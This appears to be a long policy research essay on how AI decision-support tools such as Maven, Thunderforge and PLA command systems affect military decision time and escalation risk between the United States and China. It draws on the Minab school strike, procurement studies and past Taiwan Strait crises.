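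The best-known claim about Maven is that about 20 people using it performed comparably to the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had a staff of around 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's study for CSET of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. But the two groups were not given the same task. The 2003 cell was fighting a war with the computers and communications of its day, while the corps was running exercises that it had designed itself. Some of the saving in staff probably came from putting maps, messages and target lists into one program, which does not require AI.

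The figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour comes from the same corps, which aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. People sometimes describe this goal as something Maven can already do.

Planning teams using Thunderforge finished their mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with results as good or better, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news item that relays a Breaking Defense promotion for a Scale AI e-book. The item identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization" and gives neither the number of teams nor the method for judging quality. If the figure is accurate, ten hours of work would take about six and a half. Mission analysis, in which staff work out what their orders require before drafting courses of action, is only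 one step in planning. The improvement is much smaller than those claimed for targeting, but it is probably a better guide to the work of a theatre headquarters. Air Force trials of AI-generated plans have recorded errors as well as faster planning.

The 2026 campaign provides the first figures from a large war. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the 24 hours after the attack began on 28 February. According to Harper, Stanley says Maven helped them hit 13,000 in 38 days. These are officials' counts, and they do not show how many targets the same forces would have hit without Maven.

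Anthropic's language model Claude, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites earlier reports. But a March New York Times article, reprinted in Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, states that Claude does not directly create targets and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. It is unclear how far the suggested targets overlap with those hit in the thousand strikes.

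Staff had prepared target lists before the war, so the first-day total also does not measure how many targets they can find in a day. If forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and 13,000 in all, they averaged about 324 a day over the other 37 days, a drop of about two thirds while the software stayed in use. Aircraft, munitions, weather and the supply of worthwhile targets can all limit a campaign once staff can produce lists quickly. Stanley himself asked whether American supply chains could sustain such a rate for months or years.

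The clearest evidence that these systems save time comes from the preparation of target lists. In earlier wars, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed list and checking that each target fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff do much of this in minutes, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry who were interviewed by Bloomberg and cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. No one has published a timed comparison, but every other account also describes faster work, so such tools probably do speed up military work, which is the first claim in the argument about escalation.

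### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. No American targeting error this century has killed more children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

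The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound, and images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Targeting staff also used satellite images about seven years old, according to the New York Times.

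Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. This looks like automation bias by omission, with staff taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as its contract requires while its users rely on a check that nobody has built.

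Other officials put less weight on AI. In March, those conducting the preliminary inquiry suspected ordinary human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to Oman Observer. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cited sources who blamed people, and pointed out that reviewers with only outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that no published reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. The wrong database entry was a human failure that predated the war by years, but the reliance on Maven is relevant to why nobody caught it in 2026.

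Staff also had little time for checks. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams and that no member of those teams reviewed the site. The United States had chosen when to attack, so the shortage of time was largely its own decision. If comparing an old image of a site with a recent one takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about three eight-hour shifts for 20 people.

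Minab is therefore the best evidence so far for the second claim, that the time saved goes into a faster tempo rather than more deliberation. The software cut target-list work from hours to minutes, and commanders used it to prepare a larger assault with fewer checks. But this is a single case, known mainly from anonymous officials. The published accounts do not show whether staff without Maven, under the same orders, would have skipped the same checks or drawn up a shorter list.

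After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. It has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Zee News. The check depends on independent data. At Minab it could have helped if it had access to the analyst's note or a recent image, but with only the old image and the database entry it would have found no inconsistency.

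The official findings could answer some of these questions. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. In October officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills in both chambers would compel the Pentagon to hand over the report.

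### Who has to approve what

The main American rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally have to approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action before a contractor starts to develop it, and again before forces receive it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

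Defensive systems that protect a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them. A captain with 30 seconds to stop a supersonic missile can therefore already let a machine choose the target and fire, if the rules of engagement allow it.

Maven falls largely outside the directive because it recommends targets and leaves people to select them. A commander authorized under the rules of engagement must approve a strike, normally with advice from intelligence staff and lawyers. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says that in the Iran campaign people made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. The directive does not specify how much time people have to look at a target before they decide. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting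 may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that officials and experts cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so the Pentagon would first have to settle some basic terms.

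In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised targeting doctrine that includes a chapter on the future. In current practice a person starts each action. The new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The chapter does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine says AI will shorten the time from sensor to shooter and "increase the tempo of operations", so it assumes that forces will use the time saved to act faster.

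In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that started seven leading projects, including Agent Network, and set up a board to remove internal requirements that delay AI. In the memo, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. Congress has added modest checks in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the reviews in Directive 3000.09 and to set up a team to assess AI models.

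In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46. The office independently judges whether new systems work in realistic conditions. The services and the developers still run their own tests, but an independent tester is well placed to ask the questions that arose from Minab, such as whether users expect the software to catch errors it was never meant to catch. A smaller office will have less time for these questions as new tools arrive more quickly.

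### From Iran to the western Pacific

Iran was in several ways an easy case for the software. American commanders chose the date, and staff could prepare lists of fixed sites in advance. In a war over Taiwan, many of the most important targets would be ships and truck-mounted launchers, whose positions go out of date within minutes or hours. The speed of AI would matter more there, since a slow staff would fire at places the targets had already left. The mistakes would also differ. Crews would worry more about whether a radar contact is a destroyer or a tanker than about whether a building's use had changed since 2019. That problem is closer to the mistaken shootdowns by the cruiser Vincennes and the Patriot batteries.

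China could jam satellite links, cut cables or blind sensors, which would make outdated information harder to notice. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and if some were cut off, its map would show ships where they were last reported. Central Command staff failed to notice that their information was years out of date, even though no problems with their connections have been reported. Staff in the Pacific might have to notice within minutes that a ship's track was half an hour old.

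The Pentagon knows that it depends on distant computers. Mazol called computing power one of its biggest challenges, because the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. He wants secure computers in the main theatres and portable ones for units in the field. The funding request was still before Congress in September 2026. Until those computers arrive, a headquarters that loses its links may also lose much of its speed. Losing that speed could be more dangerous than never having had it if commanders plan around getting options in seconds and no longer have the staff to prepare them by hand.

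An error similar to the one at Minab could occur in a blockade. Suppose an analyst marks one of the ferries in the earlier example as a military transport after a landing exercise, and the ship then returns to its commercial route. If that change is recorded in a separate system, the operator will still see a yellow box around a ship carrying holidaymakers. An up-to-date image may not help, because the ferry looks the same in both roles.

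The greatest difference is that in Iran the president had already decided to attack. Maven then helped staff choose targets, weapons and the order of strikes. In the opening days of a quarantine around Taiwan, the main question would be whether to fire at all. Software that finds the nearest launcher that could hit a Chinese coast guard cutter doesn't show whether sinking the cutter would be wise. It may distort the decision if it produces strike options in seconds while the assessment of China's intentions takes two days. Agent Network's designers could reduce that danger by having it also offer shadowing, warning and waiting as options.

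A mistaken strike on China would also be harder to contain. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Hindustan Times, but the administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Months later, the official findings were still secret. If American missiles hit the wrong radar station in Fujian, Chinese leaders would want an explanation the same day. Without one, they might conclude that the strike was deliberate.

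Iran did not have comparable tools, so the campaign cannot show how decision time changes when both sides have them. It does show what an attacker with AI can do to a defender, and that may influence a crisis before anyone fires. American officials present 13,000 targets in 38 days as proof that the software works, but Chinese officers, who have followed Maven's development in their own commentary, can use that figure to estimate how little warning they would get.

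## What Chinese military documents show

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no counterpart to the American record in Iran. Outsiders learn about its AI tools from doctrine, papers by its officers and engineers, purchase requests and state media reports on exercises. These sources show fairly clearly what the PLA wants AI to do, but much less clearly what its headquarters can already do with it.

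### Attacking the enemy's system

The PLA divides its modernization into mechanization, which added machinery; informatization, which added networks and data; and intelligentization, which adds AI. It uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for warfare that uses AI throughout sensing, command and weapons.

Chinese military theorists treat an opposing force as a system that stops working once a few vital parts fail. In system destruction warfare, as they call it, Chinese forces would strike an opponent's communication networks, sensors and command posts to paralyse it. A newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, adds AI to help find the weak points. Probasco and colleagues base their account of both concepts on the Pentagon's 2022 and 2024 reports on China's military.

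Suppose an American destroyer east of Taiwan gets most of its information about the strait from a patrol aircraft, through one satellite. PLA staff would collect radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted signals, and software would use the pattern of transmissions to work out how much the destroyer relies on that satellite. The PLA could then jam the link instead of attacking a ship built to defend itself, and move its own forces while the destroyer's crew had only old information. Its staff would have to work quickly, because the Americans might restore the link or find another within the hour.

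Such an attack would shorten the American decision window because faster Chinese planning reduces the warning time and the jamming slows the processing of any warning. In the air base example with AI on both sides, the commander had 5 minutes to decide, and interference that raised processing time from 5 minutes to 10 would use up all of them.

*Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) reports that PLA theorists expect command and information systems to be the first targets in a war, and that the PLA has worked for decades to protect its own. It has an extensive underground network of fibre-optic cables, supplemented by satellites and shortwave radio. Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, judges that the PLA's systems have more resilience and redundancy than the American and NATO systems it studied. This could reduce the pressure on Chinese leaders to strike first, because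 they have less reason to act early if they expect their communications to survive.

### The "command brain"

Most military AI that outsiders can observe in China guides drones and other uncrewed systems. According to *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025), PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step, though a distant one. They hope eventually to build a "command brain", software that would help run a whole battle. Simulations are meant to train soldiers who have never fought and to produce data from which the software can learn. That data would have the same weakness as the overnight simulations planned for Thunderforge, because it would rely on guesses about the opponent, in this case Chinese guesses about how American commanders would behave.

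NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, describes three phases in which language models might take over command work. In the first, staff would use a model to analyse a mission before combat, for instance by asking it about similar past wars. In the second, the model would write reconnaissance plans, firing plans and entire operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the last, AI would dominate decisions during the battle.

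PLA leaders have usually described a partnership between humans and machines instead. In 2016 Liu Guozhi, who then ran the science and technology commission of China's top military body, predicted that the highest form of intelligence would combine the two. Kania nevertheless finds the PLA more pragmatic than Western militaries were in the same years. Its writers looked for whatever would work in battle and did not treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement.

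Engineers at the PLA's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang have gone furthest in giving AI command, but only in simulation. They built a "virtual commander" that imitates a human commander's experience, thought patterns and personality, including the flaws. The South China Morning Post reported that it has supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the PLA, but that the team strictly confines it to a laboratory.

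Nouwens lists the obstacles that PLA researchers see: too little trustworthy data, too few skilled people, unreliable software, bias and political risk. The lack of data may be the hardest to fix. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* (Li, Liu and Zheng, 2026) calls the scarcity of well-labelled military intelligence data a persistent limitation. Its task, extracting names, places and organisations from text, is fairly simple. The shortage would be worse for a command brain, because nobody has data from a modern war between China and the United States.

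*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), written partly by researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, found that existing language models made things up too often for analysts to use their output directly for military intelligence. To address this, the team built ChatBIT by further training Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 military dialogue records. ChatBIT outscored a similar model, Vicuna-13B, on measures that count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. These scores do not show that ChatBIT stopped inventing facts, because an answer that names the wrong port can still share most of its words with the right one.

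Software could also mislead a commander by confirming what they already believe. Liu (2026) reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, warned in June 2026 of models that alter facts to match a user's biases. Kania describes a 2022 PLA Daily warning about a "cocoon" effect, in which algorithms show a commander more and more of the same kind of information. An extra hour would do little to correct either problem if the commander spent it reading more confirmation of a first guess.

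### Nine thousand requests

The procurement study by Probasco and colleagues gives the broadest view of what the PLA has tried to buy. They started with a large collection of documents that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024 to invite bids from Chinese companies. They used keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to pick out more than 9,000 related to AI. The same model translated the documents into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked it against the Chinese originals.

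The figure of 9,000 covers much more than decision support. The team counted any request that might support the development or use of AI or autonomous systems, including data collection and smart manufacturing. The study focused on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and training to later work. The team did not count requests by type because many were vague or covered several tasks, so the study does not show what share concerned decision support.

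The PLA wanted software for senior headquarters that would forecast unrest and display major events on a map. In one request, it also wanted the software to predict "the future direction of such events". Other tools would help set military objectives, allocate resources and coordinate forces across land, sea, air and space.

Most of the targeting requests were about finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were about assessing strike damage. The PLA wanted to combine satellite, radar and video data, see through camouflage, and help missiles distinguish targets from their surroundings. This resembles the early stages of Maven's work. If it succeeded, it would shorten the time between sighting an American ship and having a position accurate enough to fire at.

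The PLA paid particular attention to ships and submarines. To find submarines, it asked for software to recognise them from underwater sound, and for predictions of water temperature and salinity, which affect sonar's range. It also wanted to learn the normal pattern of merchant traffic from ships' position signals, so that unusual movements would stand out. In a blockade, Chinese staff could use this baseline to notice a tanker that had switched off its transmitter, or to detect a convoy's formation earlier than its organisers expected.

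The PLA also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres), roughly two and a half times the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. One operator cannot steer 80 aircraft separately, so software would probably handle much of the moment-to-moment control.

The PLA requested some tools that would degrade an opponent's information, such as ones to interfere with satellite communications and an "intelligent deepfake system" that could work with material in at least ten languages. It also asked for ways to detect deepfakes, so it evidently expects to face them too.

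Many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver, and most budgets were small. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was trying out many prototypes and did not expect all of them to succeed. Work on the last requests in the collection would often have finished during 2025, so the PLA may already know which ideas failed, but the documents do not show which ones.

The study states that it had no classified documents and no information about how well the products performed or whether any unit adopted them. It found no requests for major weapons systems. Other researchers will have trouble checking the quotations because the requests are no longer online and the study doesn't cite individual documents, though its authors invite questions about them. The study is good evidence that the PLA wants to speed up military work with AI, but it cannot show that the PLA has done so.

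### From the laboratory to exercises

The clearest published account of an exercise is in *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025). In this PLA exercise, a system made by the state arms company Norinco sent out drones and used their data to model the battlefield and track targets. It then drew up strike plans, passed firing data to the weapons and carried out follow-up strikes. If the description is accurate, the system handles nearly every step from finding a target to striking it. But the exercise does not show how many units have the system, or whether it would work if an opponent jammed the drones.

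Norinco showed nine other AI-enabled combat systems at the Zhuhai air show in 2024, according to Defense One (2025). One combined armoured vehicles, drone swarms and electronic warfare in a "synthetic brigade". Chinese analysts claimed that such brigades were ahead of American ones in digital equipment. An air show is a place to sell weapons, so the claim is better evidence of Chinese confidence than of performance, though confidence can matter in a crisis.

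Kania mentions War Skull, a decision-support system that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology developed through wargame competitions. She writes that the system has reportedly begun to move into operational use, and she expects the PLA has done more than it shows in public. Nouwens, however, writes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has adopted AI because reliable information is unavailable. The passages that Probasco and colleagues cite from the Pentagon's China reports explain doctrine but do not establish the extent of adoption.

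State media have shown less ambitious uses in more detail. According to Wong, in *PLA Navy drill uses AI to trim warship’s magnetic field*, the navy used AI in a drill to reduce a warship's magnetic field, which makes the ship harder for mines and sensors to detect, and state media reported a 60% gain in efficiency. This use has little to do with decision time.

Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) describe a Rocket Force brigade that uses AI to make its simulated battles more realistic in an October PLA Daily report, *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*. In one drill, an unidentified aircraft approaches at a height of 1,000 metres. The commander judges the threat high and puts the unit on full alert. Jamming fails, and the crew keeps its sights on the aircraft, which turns out to be a drone, as it closes from five kilometres to one. The system keeps recalculating the aim during the approach.

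People give all the orders in that drill. The AI runs the opponent and then analyses which team reacted slowly and where coordination broke down. Units trained this way will probably react faster. The reporters mention no drill in which the aircraft was harmless and the right decision was to hold fire.

### The 43% claim

In April 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that a Chinese system could make battlefield decisions 43% faster than human commanders. The claim comes from a paper that a National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) team led by Bo Huang published on 12 March in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation*, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). Many readers learned of it from the South China Morning Post.

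The system is a digital staff officer for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. It combines a language model with a continually updated map and looks for the most important facts the commander doesn't have. The team tested it in a simulated landing on a defended beach, alongside five military experts who had served for an average of 12 years and researched amphibious warfare.

During the simulation, the system detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move. It compared this with military doctrine and identified a possible ambush, because the location of the enemy's reserves was unknown. Within seconds it assigned reconnaissance units to look for them, according to La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026). But Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* describes the same step as a recommendation,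 which a commander can refuse before the units leave.

The news reports also give different baselines. CW Pakistan's headline compares the system with human commanders, but its text and Digi24's both describe the command team as acting 43% faster "than before". If so, the figure compares the team using the software with how it worked previously, and would not show that a machine is faster than people. The five experts' role in the comparison remains unclear.

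The 43% figure is ambiguous. It could mean that the system cut the time for each cycle by 43%, so a 10-minute cycle would take 5.7 minutes, or that the team completed 43% more cycles in the same time, so each would take about 7 minutes. La República reports that response time fell by almost half, which fits the first interpretation better. CW Pakistan gives neither the times in minutes nor the number of runs.

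The 43% reduction applies to the whole loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A team can shorten that loop by sorting reports faster, which gives the commander more time to think, or by thinking less. Suppose a 10-minute loop consists of 6 minutes of staff work, 2 minutes for the commander's decision and 2 minutes for the response. Cutting 4.3 minutes from staff work would still leave the commander 2 minutes to decide, but a team could save the same total by cutting the decision to a few seconds and saving the rest elsewhere. Researchers would have to time each step separately to know where the time was saved.

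A second figure, more than 90% accuracy under jamming, measures how well the system recalled important data when communications failed, not how often its decisions were right. A system that perfectly recalls an enemy's position from an hour ago can still send soldiers to the wrong place if the enemy has moved.

The developers acknowledge some limits. The system relies on historical data and may perform poorly in situations without precedent. It also has a "cold start" problem, because it has no reference point when a commander is new or has no recorded decisions. The team trained it for coastal operations and has not tested it in cities or mountains, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus.

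CW Pakistan's text says only that the team has built the system into a command platform capable of supporting battalion operations, although several headlines announced that the PLA had deployed it. A dispute over an earlier report is another reason for caution. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post, citing a paper in the same journal, reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which owns one of those models, fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the newspaper had misread the paper because it was badly written, and that the paper described neither a military AI nor such an experiment.

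The NUDT result is about as large as the 36% saving that Scale AI advertised for Thunderforge, and both figures come from people with an interest in the product. If the NUDT result holds up, it suggests that software can speed up a battalion staff once troops are ashore, when leaders in Beijing, Taipei and Washington would already have made the decisions that started the war.

### Commanders, committees and the purge

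The PLA may need AI decision support more than the American military does, because few PLA officers have combat experience. Chinese critics have long worried about "peace disease", the complacency of an army that has gone long without war. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle.

Since 2015 Chinese military leaders, including Xi Jinping, have criticised some commanders for the "five incapables": being unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision support partly because it does not trust these officers' judgement. Kania warns against dismissing the PLA's progress since then, which includes tougher exercises against specialised opposing forces and training junior commanders to use more initiative.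 According to Chinese reports, however, the problem has still not been fully solved.

How fast a PLA headquarters can decide also depends on the Communist Party's role in command. A commander shares authority with a political commissar, and the unit's party committee decides major questions collectively. The regulations allow commanders to act first in an emergency and report to the committee afterwards.

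Software could make this system more workable in fast warfare. In an invented example, a Chinese headquarters has 180 minutes' warning, its staff need 90 to prepare options and its forces need 60 to respond, which leaves the committee 30 minutes to decide. If software cuts staff work to 20 minutes, the committee has 100. But if American AI also reduces the warning to 90 minutes, the committee has only 10, which is hardly enough for a meeting. The commander would then have to use the emergency rule, or the committee would have to agree in advance on what to do, which is a form of pre-delegation.

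The purge at the top of the PLA makes it harder to predict what commanders would do. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the commission's Joint Staff Department. Only one of the six commission members Xi appointed in 2022 was left, a discipline official who had never commanded troops in the field. Liu's post, which is central to operational planning, was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution, according to Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026).

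Lim sees both the purge and the enthusiasm for AI as responses to Xi's lack of trust in his commanders. Nouwens similarly suggests that the leadership might turn to AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. But a leader who relies on software must trust the people who build it and supply its data. The discipline campaign has also reached elite weapons scientists, and Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) warns that a broad or prolonged crackdown could damage the expertise that military innovation depends on.

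PLA Daily continues to insist that commanders make the final decision. Lim ran a keyword search of more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that gave a human commander the final decision when forces use AI. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of AI articles making this point rose less steeply, from about one in 21 to one in 16. Because the newspaper prints only what the institution authorises, Lim takes the counts as a sign of official commitment, not of officers' private beliefs.

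After a purge, PLA Daily's insistence on human judgement might have unintended effects. An officer who alone bears responsibility for a decision, and who has seen senior generals disappear, may pass it up to Beijing. That would slow the PLA down and give American leaders more time. Another officer might follow the software's advice because, after a failure, accepting it would be easier to explain than overruling it. That would be faster, but it would produce the automation bias that the insistence on human judgement is meant to prevent. Both could happen in the same headquarters, with staff accepting the software's advice on routine matters and referring dangerous decisions upward.

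### How American speed looks from Beijing

PLA writers drew a lesson from the Iran campaign, in which American staff used Maven to help choose targets. Two weeks after the campaign ended, a military commentary said AI-driven warfare was at a turning point and that it was "inevitable" that the PLA would have to embrace AI to gain an advantage. This account comes from Loosley (2026), *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*, a mailing-list post that relays the South China Morning Post's summary. The post also lists a headline about a Chinese warning to the United States not to let AI "determine life and death" on the battlefield. Chinese officials can sincerely hold both positions, because a government may fear what its opponent's software will do and conclude that it needs its own.

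The same reasoning appears in a comment printed with Zhang and colleagues' report on the Rocket Force brigade. According to the comment, soldiers must master AI because whoever masters a new technology first holds the initiative, and they need to be a step ahead of the enemy. Paparo had nearly the same aim when he promised the Senate "first mover advantage." In the earlier model, this competition to be first can leave both sides with less time, even though each wants more.

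China's use of AI could also make its decisions harder to influence. Nouwens expects a greater risk of escalation if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, because outsiders would not understand how the PLA reaches decisions or what data it uses. Probasco and colleagues raise the related problem that software could misread signals. For example, Washington might advise Americans to leave Taiwan as a precaution. An experienced diplomat in Beijing could ask an American counterpart what the advice meant, but forecasting software that had learned to treat evacuations as a sign of war might just raise its estimate of the danger. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss the responsible use of decision support, but consider a binding agreement unlikely.

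## What earlier crises and accidents show

The United States and China have confronted each other several times since the Cold War, mostly before either had AI decision support. Crews have used automated warning and air-defence systems since before the Cold War ended. These cases provide real decision times to replace some of the invented ones in the model, and show which mistakes people made in the time they had.

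### The missile tests of 1995–96

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 arose from a US decision in May 1995 to grant Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to visit Cornell University, where he had studied. In July, China fired missiles into the sea north of Taiwan, three days after announcing the tests. On 5 March 1996, less than three weeks before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, China announced another round, with target zones close to the ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung. It fired the first of these missiles on 8 March. Within about a day, Defense Secretary William Perry warned a senior Chinese official visiting Washington of grave consequences if missiles hit Taiwan. President Clinton sent one aircraft carrier group towards the island and ordered a second from the Persian Gulf. The tests stopped, and Taiwan held the election on 23 March.

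In March 1996, Washington had three days between China's announcement of missile tests near Taiwan and the first launch, and two more weeks before Taiwan's presidential election. Software that found the launchers sooner would have added little, because China had published the dates and target zones. Clinton's advisers needed to know whether Beijing would stop at tests.

Faster decisions might have done harm. In the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, the PLA had little ability to find and hit a carrier at sea, so Chinese commanders did not risk missing a brief chance to strike if they waited. With today's satellites, missiles and targeting software, commanders on both sides could fear acting too late.

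### Drills with less notice

In recent years China has put military pressure on Taiwan partly through large exercises. The two-day drill Joint Sword-2024A began on 23 May 2024, three days after President Lai Ching-te took office, and the PLA announced it that morning. Taiwan could see the ships and aircraft, but RSIS notes that political signalling, coercion and preparation for conflict all remained plausible explanations.

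Counts of ships and aircraft were a poor guide to how serious a drill was. Taiwan reported 27 naval vessels on one day in May 2024, 153 aircraft on one day that October, and 21 warships and 71 aircraft in a drill in April 2025, according to TRT World's *Taiwan mobilises aircraft and ships as China conducts large-scale war drills*. Software that measured the drills by number of aircraft would have rated October's more than twice as large as April's, but Su Tzu-yun, a military expert in Taipei, thought the April drill was about the same size as both earlier ones.

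China's "Justice Mission 2025" drill followed weeks of ambiguous warnings. On 3 December 2025 Taiwan's intelligence chief, Tsai Ming-yen, said China might turn seemingly routine activity into drills aimed at the island, according to AFP's *Taiwan says China deploys warships in 'military operations'* (2025). More than 100 Chinese ships were at sea across East Asia that week, though the number close to Taiwan had not risen much. One official said the ships created risks for all sides, while another source called them "apparently just routine exercises", according to a Reuters report carried by Telegraph India, *Over 100 Chinese ships deployed in East Asia*. The drill began on 29 December, 26 days after Tsai spoke. The PLA then gave one day's notice of ten hours of live fire in five zones around the island, Dawn reported.

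In November 2026 Taiwan had even less information, because China named no exercise. China's navy had announced on 14 October that the carrier Liaoning would train in the western Pacific. On 3 November Taiwan reported 49 Chinese military aircraft in 24 hours, the highest daily count of 2026 until then, according to ABC Color's *China mantiene desplegados más de cien buques en el Pacífico occidental* (2026). A Taiwanese official told Reuters that the operation was larger than Justice Mission 2025 and included simulated attacks on cities. By 13 November the number of ships in nearby waters had fallen to about 70.

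A foreign intelligence source quoted by Reuters thought the silence was deliberate, because it let Beijing apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash. Silence also leaves the other side with less information. When the PLA publishes a drill's zones and hours, the other side can check whether ships leave on time and treat any ship that stays as a warning.

Faster detection would have changed little in any of these drills, since governments saw the ships early. A faster response could have done harm. If Taiwan had moved its missile launchers into the field when Tsai gave his warning, their crews would have spent 26 days on alert, where Chinese satellites could see them, before the named drill began. But visible precautions do not always make a crisis worse. Taiwan deployed land-based missile systems during the April 2025 drill, and China still ended the drill the next day.

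### The collision near Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell more than 2,000 metres before its pilot regained control. Its crew of 24 sent distress calls, got no answer and landed without permission at a base on Hainan, where Chinese forces detained them.

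The two pilots had seconds to avoid each other, and the American crew had perhaps half an hour to save the aircraft and destroy its secrets. Leaders had days, but the two governments were slow to make contact. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get Chinese officials to take his calls, and about 12 hours passed before he met an assistant foreign minister. Presidents George W. Bush and Jiang Zemin apparently did not speak while China held the crew. Diplomats ended the dispute with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the unauthorised landing. The crew left on 12 April.

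Better software might have helped American staff reconstruct the collision, but it could not have made anyone in Beijing answer the phone. Chinese leaders relied on reports from their local forces, who blamed the American pilot for turning into the fighter. Faster reporting would have brought them that version sooner without making it more accurate. The slow pace may have helped, because it gave diplomats time to write a letter that each government could present to its public in its own way.

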